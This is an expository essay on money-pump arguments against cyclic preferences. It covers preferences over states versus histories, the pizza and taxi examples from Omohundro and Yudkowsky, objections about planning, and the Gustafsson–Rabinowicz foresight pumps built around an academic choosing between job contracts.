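# When going round in circles is irrational: preference cycles over states and preferences over histories

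## States, histories and coherent preferences

A money-pump argument is meant to show that some pattern of preferences is irrational. It describes a series of offers, called a *money pump*, that an agent with those preferences would accept one after another, leaving it with less than it could have kept for free. The usual target is preferences that run in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) credits the basic idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Philosophers and economists have since used it to defend the view that rational agents rank their options consistently. Some writers on artificial intelligence also use it to predict how very capable AI systems would behave.

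*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post that argues against such predictions, gives a simple example. An agent in San Francisco pays $50 to go to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. If it cares only about which city it is in and how much money it has, it has spent $150 to end up where it started and would have done better to stay at home. But if it likes travelling in a circle, it has bought a round trip at a price it was willing to pay. The journeys and payments are the same in both cases, so an observer could not tell from them which preferences the agent has.

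The difference is in what the traveller's preferences are about. A *state* is how things stand at one moment, which here means the city the traveller is in and the money it holds. A *history* (often called a *trajectory*) is a whole sequence of states and actions over time. According to the post, no theorem requires an agent's preferences to be about states rather than histories, so anyone who calls the traveller irrational has to supply that premise separately. The post's author has since lost confidence in its exact definitions, but not in its broad point.

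### Preferences that run in a circle

An agent *strictly prefers* B to A, written B ≻ A, if it ranks B as better than A. No agent can strictly prefer B to A and A to B at the same time. Strict preference is *transitive* if an agent that prefers C to B and B to A always prefers C to A. In a *preference cycle*, B ≻ A and C ≻ B but A ≻ C, which violates transitivity.

It is not hard to end up with cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a systematic defence of such arguments, gives the example of someone choosing whether to have one, two or three lumps of sugar in her coffee. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. So she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

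A *utility function* u represents an agent's preferences if it gives every object of preference a number, with u(B) > u(A) exactly when B ≻ A. No utility function can represent a cycle. The proof takes two lines:

- B ≻ A and C ≻ B require u(B) > u(A) and u(C) > u(B), and therefore u(C) > u(A).
- A ≻ C requires u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the first line.

The proof works only if the A at the end is the same object as the A at the start. Suppose the traveller distinguishes San Francisco before the trip (A) from San Francisco after it (A′). Its preferences are then B ≻ A, C ≻ B and A′ ≻ C, which can be represented by assigning 0 to A, 1 to B, 2 to C and 3 to A′.

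Payments alone can create such a distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector with cyclic preferences who pays 10 cents for each swap. If her state is a pair consisting of the stamp she holds and the cents she has paid, she prefers (B, 10) to (A, 0), (C, 20) to (B, 10), and (A, 30) to (C, 20). These preferences don't form a cycle, because (A, 0) and (A, 30) are different states. They form a cycle only if she also prefers holding stamp A having paid nothing to holding it having paid 30 cents. A collector who cares only about stamps and cents will have that preference, but one who also cares about how she got the stamp might not.

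The entry also names two assumptions that the pump needs. She must be able to compare combinations of stamps and money, and there must always be some price she would pay for the next swap, whatever trades she has already made. If she gets fed up after two swaps and won't pay for a third, the pump stops.

Donald Davidson argued against cycles on the grounds that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, much as it is part of what "longer than" means. Another argument is that a cycle gives no help to someone choosing among A, B and C, since whichever she picks, she prefers one of the others. According to the entry, however, preferences can guide choice under much weaker conditions than full transitivity. Neither argument settles what A, B and C are. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) asks when a goal can take the form of a reward signal, and it requires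 transitivity of preferences over histories. So an agent that cares about its path can also have cyclic preferences, but the cycles would be among paths.

The complaint against the traveller who cares only about city and money is that it followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other available plan is never worse and in at least one case better by the agent's own preferences. Staying at home ends in the same city with $150 more. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay that makes the same complaint about a penny lost on pizza, acknowledges in a footnote that this assumes the agent prefers more money to less, and offers wasted time as a substitute for readers who object. The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* goes further, arguing that although mathematicians can prove theorems about utility without substantive assumptions, a money-pump argument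 needs assumptions that may well be false to reach its conclusion.

### Loops without cycles, cycles without loops

A *loop* is behaviour that returns to where it started, such as moving from A to B to C and back to A. It need not come from a preference cycle. A postal worker takes a bus from the depot to one village, then to a second, then back to the depot, and pays three fares. Her preference for delivering the letters is enough to explain the whole trip. Similarly, someone scouting may pay to travel from a good place to a bad one and back because she wanted to find out what was there.

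An agent can also have a preference cycle without ever going in a loop. If nobody offers the coffee drinker a swap, she drinks the cup she has. Even a series of offers may not produce a loop. Suppose an agent with the cycle above holds A and knows that exactly three offers are coming: B for A, then C for B, then A for C at a charge of one dollar. It prefers A minus a dollar to C, so it can foresee that it would accept the last offer. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A minus a dollar, which it likes less than B. So it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and loses nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that foresight defeats this standard pump and responds with a different one.

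### Three things a utility function can score

A chess player wants to win, but she may also enjoy a novel position at move 23 or the look on her opponent's face at move 38. Schwarz's *Aggregating utility across time* uses chess to distinguish three ways of modelling an agent that makes a series of choices.

*Final-state utility* assigns a number only to the state in which things end up. In a game, it depends only on the result, not on the moves. Decision theorists often write in a way that suggests they have this kind of utility in mind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, represents a series of choices as a tree and assigns utilities to the "final outcomes" at the tips of its branches. But a final outcome can include more than a final state. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, it is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, including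 its route if the agent cares about that.

*Summed reward* adds up amounts that the agent earns at each step, either for being in a state or for making a move. This is the usual method in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the score G of a history:

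G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here s₀, s₁, … are the states, a₀, a₁, … are the actions, R is the reward for a single step, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

*History utility* assigns a number to the whole history, and the number need not break up into amounts for the separate steps.

In an example that illustrates all three, the traveller starts with $200 and has four steps. It goes from San Francisco (A) to San Jose (B), then to Berkeley (C), then back to San Francisco, where it stays for the fourth step. Each $50 counts as one point, and A is worth 1 point, B 4 and C 3.

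- The final-state utility is the value of the last city plus the money left.
- The summed reward is the value of the city at the end of each step, less any fare, with no discounting.
- The history utility gives 10 points for a completed circuit of the three cities, less fares, and ignores everything else.

| Path over four steps | Final-state utility | Summed reward | History utility |
|---|---|---|---|
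| A → B → C → A, then stay | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 6 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Stay in A throughout | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 0 |
| A → B, then stay | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 15 | −1 |

The loop is a mistake under the final-state utility. It scores 3 less than staying at home, and the gap would be 3 whatever the cities were worth, because both paths end in A. Under the history utility, however, the loop is the traveller's best option.

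In the middle column, the loop beats staying at home, since the traveller at least spends some time in nicer places, but it loses badly to going to San Jose and stopping there. Whatever the numbers, stopping at the best place on the loop always beats paying to go round if rewards depend only on where the agent is and it can stay anywhere for free. Going round can be better when the moves earn rewards. If each ride earns 2 points for the view, less 1 for the fare, and the cities earn nothing, the loop scores 3 and staying at home scores 0. The traveller would have scored even more by taking another ride on the fourth step instead of staying put.

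Bowling and colleagues point out that the history utility can also be written as a sum, if the reward for each step is the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far. For the circuit this gives −1, −1, +9 and 0, which adds up to 7. The +9 is for going from Berkeley to San Francisco after a visit to San Jose, whereas a traveller who started in Berkeley and made the same journey would get −1. This reward therefore depends on the whole past, while reinforcement learning normally uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the most recent step.

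Bowling and colleagues need an extra axiom to guarantee Markov rewards. In its simplest form, without discounting, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to which of two equally likely histories gets an extra step at the front. The lover of circuits violates it, because a ride from San Francisco to San Jose adds 9 points before a history that continues to Berkeley and San Francisco, but only costs the fare before one that stays in San Jose.

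Schwarz has a different worry about sums, that they favor lives simply for being longer. Eleven stages of life worth 1 point each total more than a single stage worth 10, so a long and barely tolerable life ranks above a short and happy one. Worse, the ranking depends on where the scale has its zero. Subtracting 2 from every stage gives the long life −11 and the short one 8. He prefers to assign utility to the entire sequence.

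Some goals seem to require preferences over histories. The 2019 post gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. There may be no single state that shows whether she succeeded, because records can be lost or forged. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found that functions from histories to numbers can express every ranking of behaviour that summed Markov rewards can, and others too. These functions are generally intractable to optimise, and they are so permissive that any behaviour fits at least one of them.

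An agent with preferences over histories can look inconsistent to someone who records only states. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) formally allows for such preferences by defining them over a history together with a plan for continuing it. The same plan can then have a different value after a traumatic history than after an elating one.

In a related argument about medical decisions, some statisticians want to score a decision by what would have happened otherwise as well as by what did happen, so that a death the doctor caused counts for more than one the doctor failed to prevent. Gelman and Mikhaeil objected in 2025 that such a score can favour a game of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death over one with a one-in-seven chance, and that it invites money pumps. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions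 with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms, including transitivity, if they are defined over outcomes that did not happen as well as those that did. Violations can appear when the preferences are treated as being over actual outcomes alone. The proof shows that the preferences are consistent, but not that they are sensible. Nobody should pick the deadlier game, though Koch and colleagues use the same numbers in a bail hearing example where the equivalent choice looks reasonable.

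Spending $150 therefore doesn't show that the traveller was irrational unless we know what the traveller wanted. The same two questions apply whenever an agent goes round in circles: what does the argument assume the agent cares about, and, given those preferences, is the loop a mistake by the agent's own standards?

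## Pizza slices and taxi rides: a loop that costs money

The example of the traveller who pays $150 to get back to San Francisco has earlier versions. In a September 2007 talk about what to expect from AI systems that can rewrite themselves, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described an agent that would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). The agent will spend time and energy driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto, and it may then set off again.

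This agent wastes resources even though nobody sells it anything. Omohundro calls its circular preferences a *vulnerability*, meaning something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. The resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and an agent needs them for anything it does. John von Neumann and others had derived utility functions from axioms that a rational agent was supposed to accept, but an AI system that evolved in some complicated way might not obey any particular set of axioms. Omohundro therefore argued from waste. If disobeying the axioms wastes resources, a system that can change itself at least has a motive to stop.

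In *AGI-08 Talk*, written for a conference in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) changed the cities to Memphis, New York and Chicago. Omohundro added that an agent that drives in circles between them never improves its actual state by its own values, and that other agents have an incentive to find circular preferences like these and take the agent's money.

Both talks judge the loop from the agent's own point of view, and by that standard some of Omohundro's animal examples don't quite work. One is a dog chasing its tail, but a dog that enjoys the chase gets something for its energy. Another is a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Omohundro points out that the bird wasn't producing more offspring, which is a loss by evolution's standard but not obviously by the bird's. The bird wanted to drive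 off a rival that didn't exist, so its loop looks like the result of a false belief rather than a preference cycle.

The taxi example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which credits it to Omohundro. The passenger prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. In the two talks, the agents drive themselves and neither goes to San Jose. This difference matters a little because the taxi passenger also pays someone else a fare for each ride.

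### One cent for the same slice

Yudkowsky's main example is a pizza order. The customer prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom when the seller offers her pineapple instead for one cent, and she pays. Just before the pineapple slice reaches her, the seller offers to swap it for onion, and then to swap that for mushroom, both at no extra charge. She accepts both times.

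| Offer | Charge | Slice she is due to get | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any offer | – | Mushroom | 0¢ |
| Pineapple for mushroom | 1¢ | Pineapple | 1¢ |
| Onion for pineapple | Free | Onion | 1¢ |
| Mushroom for onion | Free | Mushroom | 1¢ |

If she had refused every offer, she would have had the mushroom slice and the cent. Her strategy is therefore dominated by doing nothing.

The pizza is a clearer example than the taxi because the customer never eats the pineapple or the onion. The taxi passenger spends some time in Berkeley and San Jose, and could say she got something out of being there. The pizza customer gets only the last slice, which she was going to get anyway.

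Yudkowsky argues only that she should have some ranking of the three toppings, not that she should like a particular one best. She could rank them from best to worst in six ways, or thirteen if she may be indifferent between some of them, and any of these rankings would keep her from paying to go in circles.

### What the loss depends on

The customer's three preferences don't cost her a cent by themselves. The simple pump also needs the following premises:

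- She ranks the slices the same way whatever swaps came before.
- She always prefers more money to less, other things being equal.
- At least one preference in the circle is strong enough to survive a small charge. If the seller charges for the last swap, for example, she must prefer mushroom with a cent less to onion.
- At each offer, she takes whichever of the two slices she prefers.

The customer might not end up back where she started if her ranking could change along the way. If she would feel foolish taking back a slice she had already given up, she might refuse the last swap and eat the onion slice. She would have paid a cent for a topping she originally liked less than mushroom, but by then she would no longer like it less. The example also assumes that being a cent poorer doesn't affect her taste in toppings, since she has already lost the cent before the last two swaps in the table.

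According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. The argument needs a *souring*, a version of the same thing that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise no different. Yudkowsky replaces the cent with lost time, which has one advantage, that nobody gains it. When the customer loses a cent, the seller gains one, so an objector can ask why it matters who has it.

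But spending time and money is a loss to her only if she could have used them for something else she wants. Yudkowsky describes the loss as a sacrifice of other things the agent wants. An agent with Omohundro's circular preferences that cared only about which city it was in would have little use for the saved energy except more driving. Omohundro plausibly argues that more resources help with almost any goal, but this goal may be an exception. The simplest examples therefore work best when the agent also cares about something outside the circle.

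Another problem is that someone might prefer pineapple to mushroom by so little that she wouldn't pay a cent to swap. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* tells readers who have this worry to imagine a stronger preference, such as not wanting their house burned down. Only one of the three preferences has to be worth paying for, since the seller can offer the other two swaps for free.

*Money-Pump Arguments* instead adopts the general principle that if you prefer X to Y, there is some souring of X that you still prefer to Y. This rules out an agent that escapes by refusing ever to pay for anything. A preference could be worth less than the smallest unit of money, and for such cases the book suggests a lottery. The seller could offer the pineapple with, say, a one-in-ten chance that you have to pay a cent. The seller would then make money only some of the time but would still risk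 nothing.

The premise that the customer takes the slice she prefers at each offer has attracted the most criticism. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this way of deciding *myopic choice*, in which the agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make, so the customer pays for pineapple as though she were about to eat it.

### A closed loop and a spiral

In *a confusion about preference orderings*, the pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist asks what would be wrong with going round in circles if there were no charge. The post stipulates that the state contains everything the agent cares about, so the agent has no further preferences about the order, frequency or timing of its visits to states. Any such preferences would have to go into the description of the state.

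Suppose the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. It is back in the state it started in, so by its own preferences it is no worse off than if it had stayed in A, even after ten thousand rounds. According to nostalgebraist, someone who insists that the trips were bad has lost track of what the agent prefers. The same is true for the pizza customer if all three swaps are free and she doesn't mind the wait.

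The loop is no longer harmless once the state includes the agent's money, as with the stamp collector. In the post's version, the agent starts in A with $10 and pays a dollar for each move, going to B with $9, C with $8 and then A with $7. It prefers each of these states to the one before, and the first to the last, so its preferences form a cycle, but it can't complete that cycle because it has no way to get from A with $7 back to A with $10. If it could make $3 appear from nowhere, it would be back at the start and the loop would be harmless again. Instead it moves on to B with $6 and so on, following a path that nostalgebraist pictures as a corkscrew along the money axis.

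The harm therefore depends on the fact that spent money doesn't come back. Nostalgebraist accepts this as obviously true but points out that the agent can know it too. An agent capable of even a little planning would see that following its preferences one step at a time leads to A with $7, and wouldn't do it.

A defender of the pump could reply that an agent with these preferences will make each move. But this assumes that an agent that prefers B to A will go from A to B whenever it can, which need not be true of an agent that plans. Suppose another customer has no cycle in her preferences and likes onion best, then mushroom, then pineapple. She has mushroom, and the kitchen will give her onion only in exchange for pineapple. She should swap her mushroom for pineapple, which she likes less, so that she can then get the onion. Nostalgebraist uses a case with this structure to show that an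 agent that only moves to something it prefers will get stuck, even when its preferences are well ordered.

We could redefine preference so that agents always follow it, but then anyone who thought of a clever new plan would acquire new preferences about every step of it. The second customer, for example, would count as preferring pineapple to mushroom as long as pineapple was the way to get onion. Reinforcement learning avoids this confusion by separating what the agent would like to have, expressed by a *reward function*, from how good a state is given where the agent can go from there, expressed by a *value function*. But rewards are numbers, and numbers can't be ranked in a circle, so the standard formalism doesn't cover an agent with a preference cycle.

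Nostalgebraist concludes that the money pump works only on an agent that is "kind of stupid", and that the agent loses money because of this stupidity rather than its cyclic preferences.

### Whether the cycle is to blame

The objection's point about money matters less than it seems to. If every action uses up time and free energy, as Omohundro holds, then no physical agent ever gets back to exactly where it was. An agent that cares about those resources, or about anything it could do with them, is always on a spiral, even if a very shallow one. So the closed loop is useful for testing what the argument assumes, but few real agents will be in one.

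Planning matters more. Myopic choice can also hurt an agent with well-ordered preferences, but in a different way. A myopic customer who ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom third would respond to the three original offers by paying a cent for pineapple, taking the free onion and refusing the mushroom. She ends up with onion for a cent, which she prefers to free mushroom.

This will happen with any transitive preferences over slices and money together. If she accepts only swaps that she prefers, each state is better than the last, so the final one must be better than the first. She may miss a better state that she could only reach through a worse one, as the customer with the unhelpful kitchen would, but she can't end up worse off than she started, as the customer with cyclic preferences can. One commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* appeals to the same intuition,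 that a series of improving steps shouldn't leave an agent worse off. So nostalgebraist is right that the pump needs a short-sighted agent, but wrong that the cycle isn't to blame, because the agent loses money only if it is short-sighted and has cyclic preferences.

Another commenter questions whether planning is always possible. In their example, you hold a voucher for A at some future date, and a stranger offers to swap it for a voucher for B if you add a tiny payment. You prefer B to A and have no idea whether more offers will follow, so it is hard to see what your preference could mean if it didn't tell you to accept. Then a second stranger offers C for B on the same terms, and a third offers A for C. If you accept each time, you end up with A again, minus three payments, without having ignored anything you knew.

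*Money-Pump Arguments* wouldn't count this as good evidence against you. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality, so the book requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. This is a problem for the simple pump, because an agent that doesn't know what is coming loses partly through ignorance, and one that does know can often avoid the loss.

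There is some middle ground, because an agent may know the facts but be unable to work out what follows from them. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. Yudkowsky adds that if a very powerful machine went in circles for this reason, people probably wouldn't be able to tell.

Omohundro's use of the example has a related problem. His self-improving system examines its own structure, considers every vulnerability it might have, and removes those that don't take too many resources to remove. A system with that much foresight could presumably also notice that it was about to drive to Berkeley for the second time. It might still prefer to remove the cycle, since checking every future offer for traps also uses resources. But then its reason for changing would be to avoid the checking rather than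 the driving.

### What a planner can do with a cycle

In a footnote, nostalgebraist questions an assumption behind the whole objection, that the agent can plan. A planner normally needs to know which outcome it is aiming for, and cyclic preferences give no overall ranking of outcomes. Perhaps an agent with such preferences cannot do anything worth calling planning. If so, nostalgebraist suggests, this might be the real reason to avoid them, independent of money pumps.

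The pizza customer's case shows that the doubt is partly justified. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can end up with one of four things: mushroom for free, or pineapple, onion or mushroom for a cent. Whichever she chooses, she prefers one of the others. A rule against choosing an option when she prefers another available one therefore rules out all four.

*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a more forgiving rule, the *Uncovered-Choice Rule*. It rejects an option X only if there is some other option that she prefers to X and that also beats everything X beats. Applied to the pizza, it works out as follows, assuming that she also prefers free mushroom to onion for a cent:

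- Mushroom for a cent beats only onion. Free mushroom beats it, and beats onion too, so the rule rejects mushroom for a cent.
- Free mushroom loses to pineapple, but pineapple doesn't beat onion and free mushroom does. The rule permits free mushroom.
- Pineapple loses to onion, but pineapple beats free mushroom and onion doesn't. The rule permits pineapple.
- Onion loses to mushroom at either price, but onion beats pineapple and neither mushroom does. The rule permits onion.

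The customer can tell that paying for the mushroom she already had is a bad plan, but she may still end up doing it. Suppose she picks onion as her goal and accepts the first two swaps to get it. The seller then offers mushroom at no further charge. Free mushroom is no longer available, so she is choosing between onion and mushroom for a cent, and she prefers the mushroom. She takes it and ends up with the one outcome she had ruled out at the start. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this *naive choice*. The agent makes a plan by comparing all the available outcomes, but doesn't consider whether it will stick to the plan.

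So "an agent that does not plan" is too narrow a description of the pump's victims. The customer who aimed for onion did plan, but she failed to predict her own later choices.

If she predicts them, she can escape the same way the earlier agent did when it knew three offers were coming. She pays for the pineapple and refuses the onion, because she sees that taking it would leave her with mushroom for a cent, which she likes less. Decision theorists call this *backward induction*, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the present.

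She never needed a ranking of all the outcomes, because each offer came down to a choice between two of them, and her pairwise preferences settled it. The doubt in the footnote is therefore too strong for a short series of yes-or-no offers that the agent knows about in advance, though *Money-Pump Arguments* also describes other series that exploit an agent who reasons this way.

The doubt is stronger if the seller puts all three slices on the counter, at the same price, and asks her to pick one. Backward induction doesn't help, because there is no later choice to predict. The Uncovered-Choice Rule doesn't help either, because it permits all three. She can still pick one, but her preferences give her no reason to take that slice instead of the others.

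## Three job offers: exploiting an agent that can see ahead

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) gave the first worked-out money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. Its victim, Mr. S., is much like the pizza customer who has three slices in front of her and no reason to pick one. He can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate because the title matters more to him than $500, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

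Their main complaint about Mr. S., which doesn't depend on his losing money, is that he can't make a rational choice. They suggest that such a choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and Mr. S. has no such option. They make this point before introducing a department head who knows his preferences. The head lets him switch from assistant to associate professor for $25, and then from associate to full professor for another $25. As Mr. S. walks away, the head calls him back to point out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and the story ends there. Mr. S. hasn't completed the circle, but he has already paid $50 to move to a job he likes less than the one he started with.

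In 2022 Johan Gustafsson retold the story in *Money-Pump Arguments*, with a dean who takes bribes and an academic who starts with the full professorship.

| Swap | Bribe | Contract in hand | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any swap | – | Full professor, $5,000 | $0 |
| Assistant for full | $20 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| Associate for assistant | $20 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
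| Full for associate | $20 | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

The dean then nods towards the assistant contract again.

### Foresight and a persistent dean

The obvious reply is that the academic should foresee the exploitation and refuse to take part. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who wrote in 1986 that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders."

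If the academic knows about all three offers and uses backward induction, he accepts the first swap and refuses the second, like the pizza customer who predicted her own choices. He ends up as an assistant professor who has paid $20 for a higher salary. He prefers this job to the one he had, so the dean hasn't exploited him.

The same reply works against versions of this pump with more contracts or more rounds. The academic can always keep what he has by refusing the first offer, because a refusal ends the negotiations. If he correctly predicts where accepting would lead, he will accept only if he prefers that result to what he has.

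Rabinowicz had published a version of this reply in 1995, but in the fall of 1997 he found a way around it. Suppose a persistent dean holds three meetings whatever happens, and repeats any swap offer the academic refuses at the next meeting. After one swap, the academic has the assistant contract and is $20 poorer. After two, he has the associate contract and is $40 poorer, and after three, he has the full contract and is $60 poorer.

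At the last meeting he accepts whatever swap is on offer, because he prefers the new contract and no more offers will follow. So at the second meeting he knows that refusing would mean one fewer swap in total. He accepts there too, because one more swap always gets him a contract he prefers. At the first meeting he is therefore choosing between three swaps, which would give him the full professorship minus $60, and two, which would give him the associate professorship minus $40. He prefers the first, so he makes all three swaps and pays $60 to end up with the contract he started with.

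### Paying at the first meeting

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, present a pump with fewer steps. In this version an acceptance ends the negotiations and a refusal continues them. With the dean's contracts, the decision tree looks like this:

```
Academic holds the full professorship
  |
Meeting 1: pay $20 to keep it?
  |-- accept --> full professorship, $20 poorer
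  |
refuse
  |
Meeting 2: swap it for associate, free?
  |-- accept --> associate professorship
  |
refuse
  |
Meeting 3: swap it for assistant, free?
  |-- accept --> assistant professorship
  |
refuse
  |
  +------------> full professorship, nothing paid
```

The first offer looks absurd, since the dean is asking for $20 in return for a contract the academic already has. But backward induction tells him to pay:

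1. At meeting 3 he would choose between assistant and full. He prefers assistant, so he would accept.
2. At meeting 2 he would know this, so his real choice would be between associate and assistant. He prefers associate, so he would accept.
3. At meeting 1 he knows that refusing would leave him with associate. He prefers being a full professor with $20 less, so he pays.

He could have had the same contract for nothing by refusing three times. In effect, he pays the $20 to avoid the swaps he would otherwise make.

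At the first meeting, the academic has no way to make himself refuse the later offers, so it may seem unfair to count the free contract as something he could have had. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying is reasonable for someone with his preferences. Gustafsson criticizes the preferences themselves, which are the reason the academic can't count on himself to keep the contract. If the academic ranked the three jobs from best to worst and planned in the same way, he would end up with the best one on offer.

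### Why the newer pump asks less of him

Backward induction has a well-known weakness. To decide on his first move, the academic has to predict what he would do at every later meeting, including those he could reach only by making a mistake. But if he reached one of those meetings, he would have evidence that he makes mistakes and might reasonably expect to make more.

This can stop the persistent dean. In Gustafsson's example, the academic predicts that if he accepts the first swap, he will blunder later and end up with the assistant contract, whereas if he refuses, he will end up with the associate one. He prefers the associate contract, so he refuses. Accepting would be irrational, so the blunders he predicts would occur only after an irrational choice. His expectations are therefore consistent, and the pump fails.

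The newer money pump needs the weaker assumption that the agent stays rational, and expects to, as long as he has made no irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use this assumption in a proof by contradiction.

Suppose it is rational to refuse at meeting 1. Then he is still rational at meeting 2 and still trusts his own rationality. Suppose it is also rational to refuse there. Then he would still be rational at meeting 3 and would take the assistant contract. But at meeting 2 he can foresee this, and he prefers associate to assistant, so refusing there is irrational, contrary to the second supposition. He would therefore accept associate at meeting 2. At meeting 1 he can foresee this too, and he prefers the full professorship minus $20 to associate, so refusing at meeting 1 is also irrational, contrary to the first supposition.

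The proof works because he has no more choices to make after paying the $20, so he knows what he will get without predicting his own behavior. In the version with the persistent dean, accepting the first swap leads to two more meetings. If accepting were a mistake, we could not use the weaker assumption to predict how he would behave at them.

A longer version can extract as much money as the dean likes. The dean first offers the academic the full professorship for $1,000,000.02. If the academic refuses, he can have associate for a cent less, then assistant for a cent less than that, then full again, and so on until the price reaches zero. By the same reasoning as before, he accepts the first offer. This assumes that he would still pay an extra cent for each preferred contract after losing a million dollars, though debts that large might make him care more about salary than rank. Gustafsson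 doesn't need the larger sum, since he thinks that paying anything for what you could have kept is enough to signal irrationality.

In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty tries to avoid backward induction altogether. The victim starts with one unit each of A, B and C. He can trade a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and, if he also pays a small amount, a unit of B for one of A. He prefers to make each trade whether or not he makes the others, and if he makes all three, he ends up with the same goods and less money. But the method requires goods that come in units, and the victim's preference for an extra unit can't depend on how many he already has. It would be hard to use on someone choosing a job. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that one choice might affect how rationally the victim makes the next, in which case he can't treat the trades as independent.

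### Remembering a refusal

At the third meeting the academic compares two jobs, assistant and full, and ignores everything that has happened. *Decision-tree separability* allows him to do this. On this principle, the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen, not on how the agent got there.

He could escape by rejecting it. Suppose he follows a rule never to accept a contract that he likes less than one he has already turned down. He refuses to pay the $20. At meeting 2 the rule forbids him to take associate, because he has turned down the full professorship at $20, which he likes better. At meeting 3 it forbids him to take assistant, because he has turned down associate, which he likes better. He leaves with the full professorship and all his money. The rule works only because he remembers what he refused, and at meeting 3 it makes him keep a job he likes less than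 the one on offer.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a more general approach, *resolute choice*. A resolute agent compares all the outcomes it could reach, adopts a plan that leads to one it judges worth choosing, and then carries out the plan, even at points where it would have chosen differently without one. McClennen argued for being resolute on the grounds that agents who rely on backward induction can be exploited. On this view, the academic's $20 loss shows a flaw in how he plans, not necessarily in his preferences.

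Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle *benign* if the agent can judge at least one of its options worth choosing when all of them are available, and *vicious* if the agent can't. The pumps work on both kinds, because they offer only two contracts at a time. But being resolute helps the academic only if the cycle is benign, because in a vicious cycle the academic has no plan worth adopting.

It is also unclear what would keep him to the plan at meeting 3, when the dean offers him a job he prefers. McClennen's answer, as Rabinowicz describes it, is that adopting the plan changes what the agent later judges worth choosing. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to change its preferences to avoid the pump, then the argument against the original preferences has succeeded. He also thinks that a plan that changes preferences, or makes it impossible to deviate, amounts to an extra option at the first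 meeting, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and the original decision tree doesn't include that option.

Rabinowicz disagrees about the extra option. A resolute agent still has to decide at each meeting whether to carry on with the plan, so the decision problem is the same. This seems right as a description of people who keep to their plans, but it doesn't show whether doing so is rational. Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a useful ability that people have to different degrees and can improve with practice, but not as a requirement of rationality.

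### Acting on the past and caring about it

Suppose two academics refuse the assistant contract at meeting 3 because they had planned to. The first would still rather have it, all things considered, but sticks to the plan. The second cares about sticking to plans, and prefers being a full professor who kept to his plan to being an assistant professor who abandoned it.

Only the first academic violates separability, because the past affects his choices without affecting his preferences. The second chooses what he prefers from the options he has left, and those options include facts about the past. An observer who saw only the exchange of contracts couldn't tell the two apart.

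Gustafsson objects that the first academic is irrational because he chooses against his own preference at the moment of choice. A defender might answer that following the plan is better than never having adopted it. But by meeting 3 the academic has already adopted the plan. He can now either follow it or do something he likes better, so following it no longer serves his ends.

This objection doesn't apply to the second academic. But Gustafsson defines a final outcome to include everything the agent cares about, so the pump can cover more than states such as which contract he holds and how much money he has. The three options could be whole careers, each including the route by which he got there. If he preferred those careers in a circle, and someone could offer him the swaps, the argument would apply to him too.

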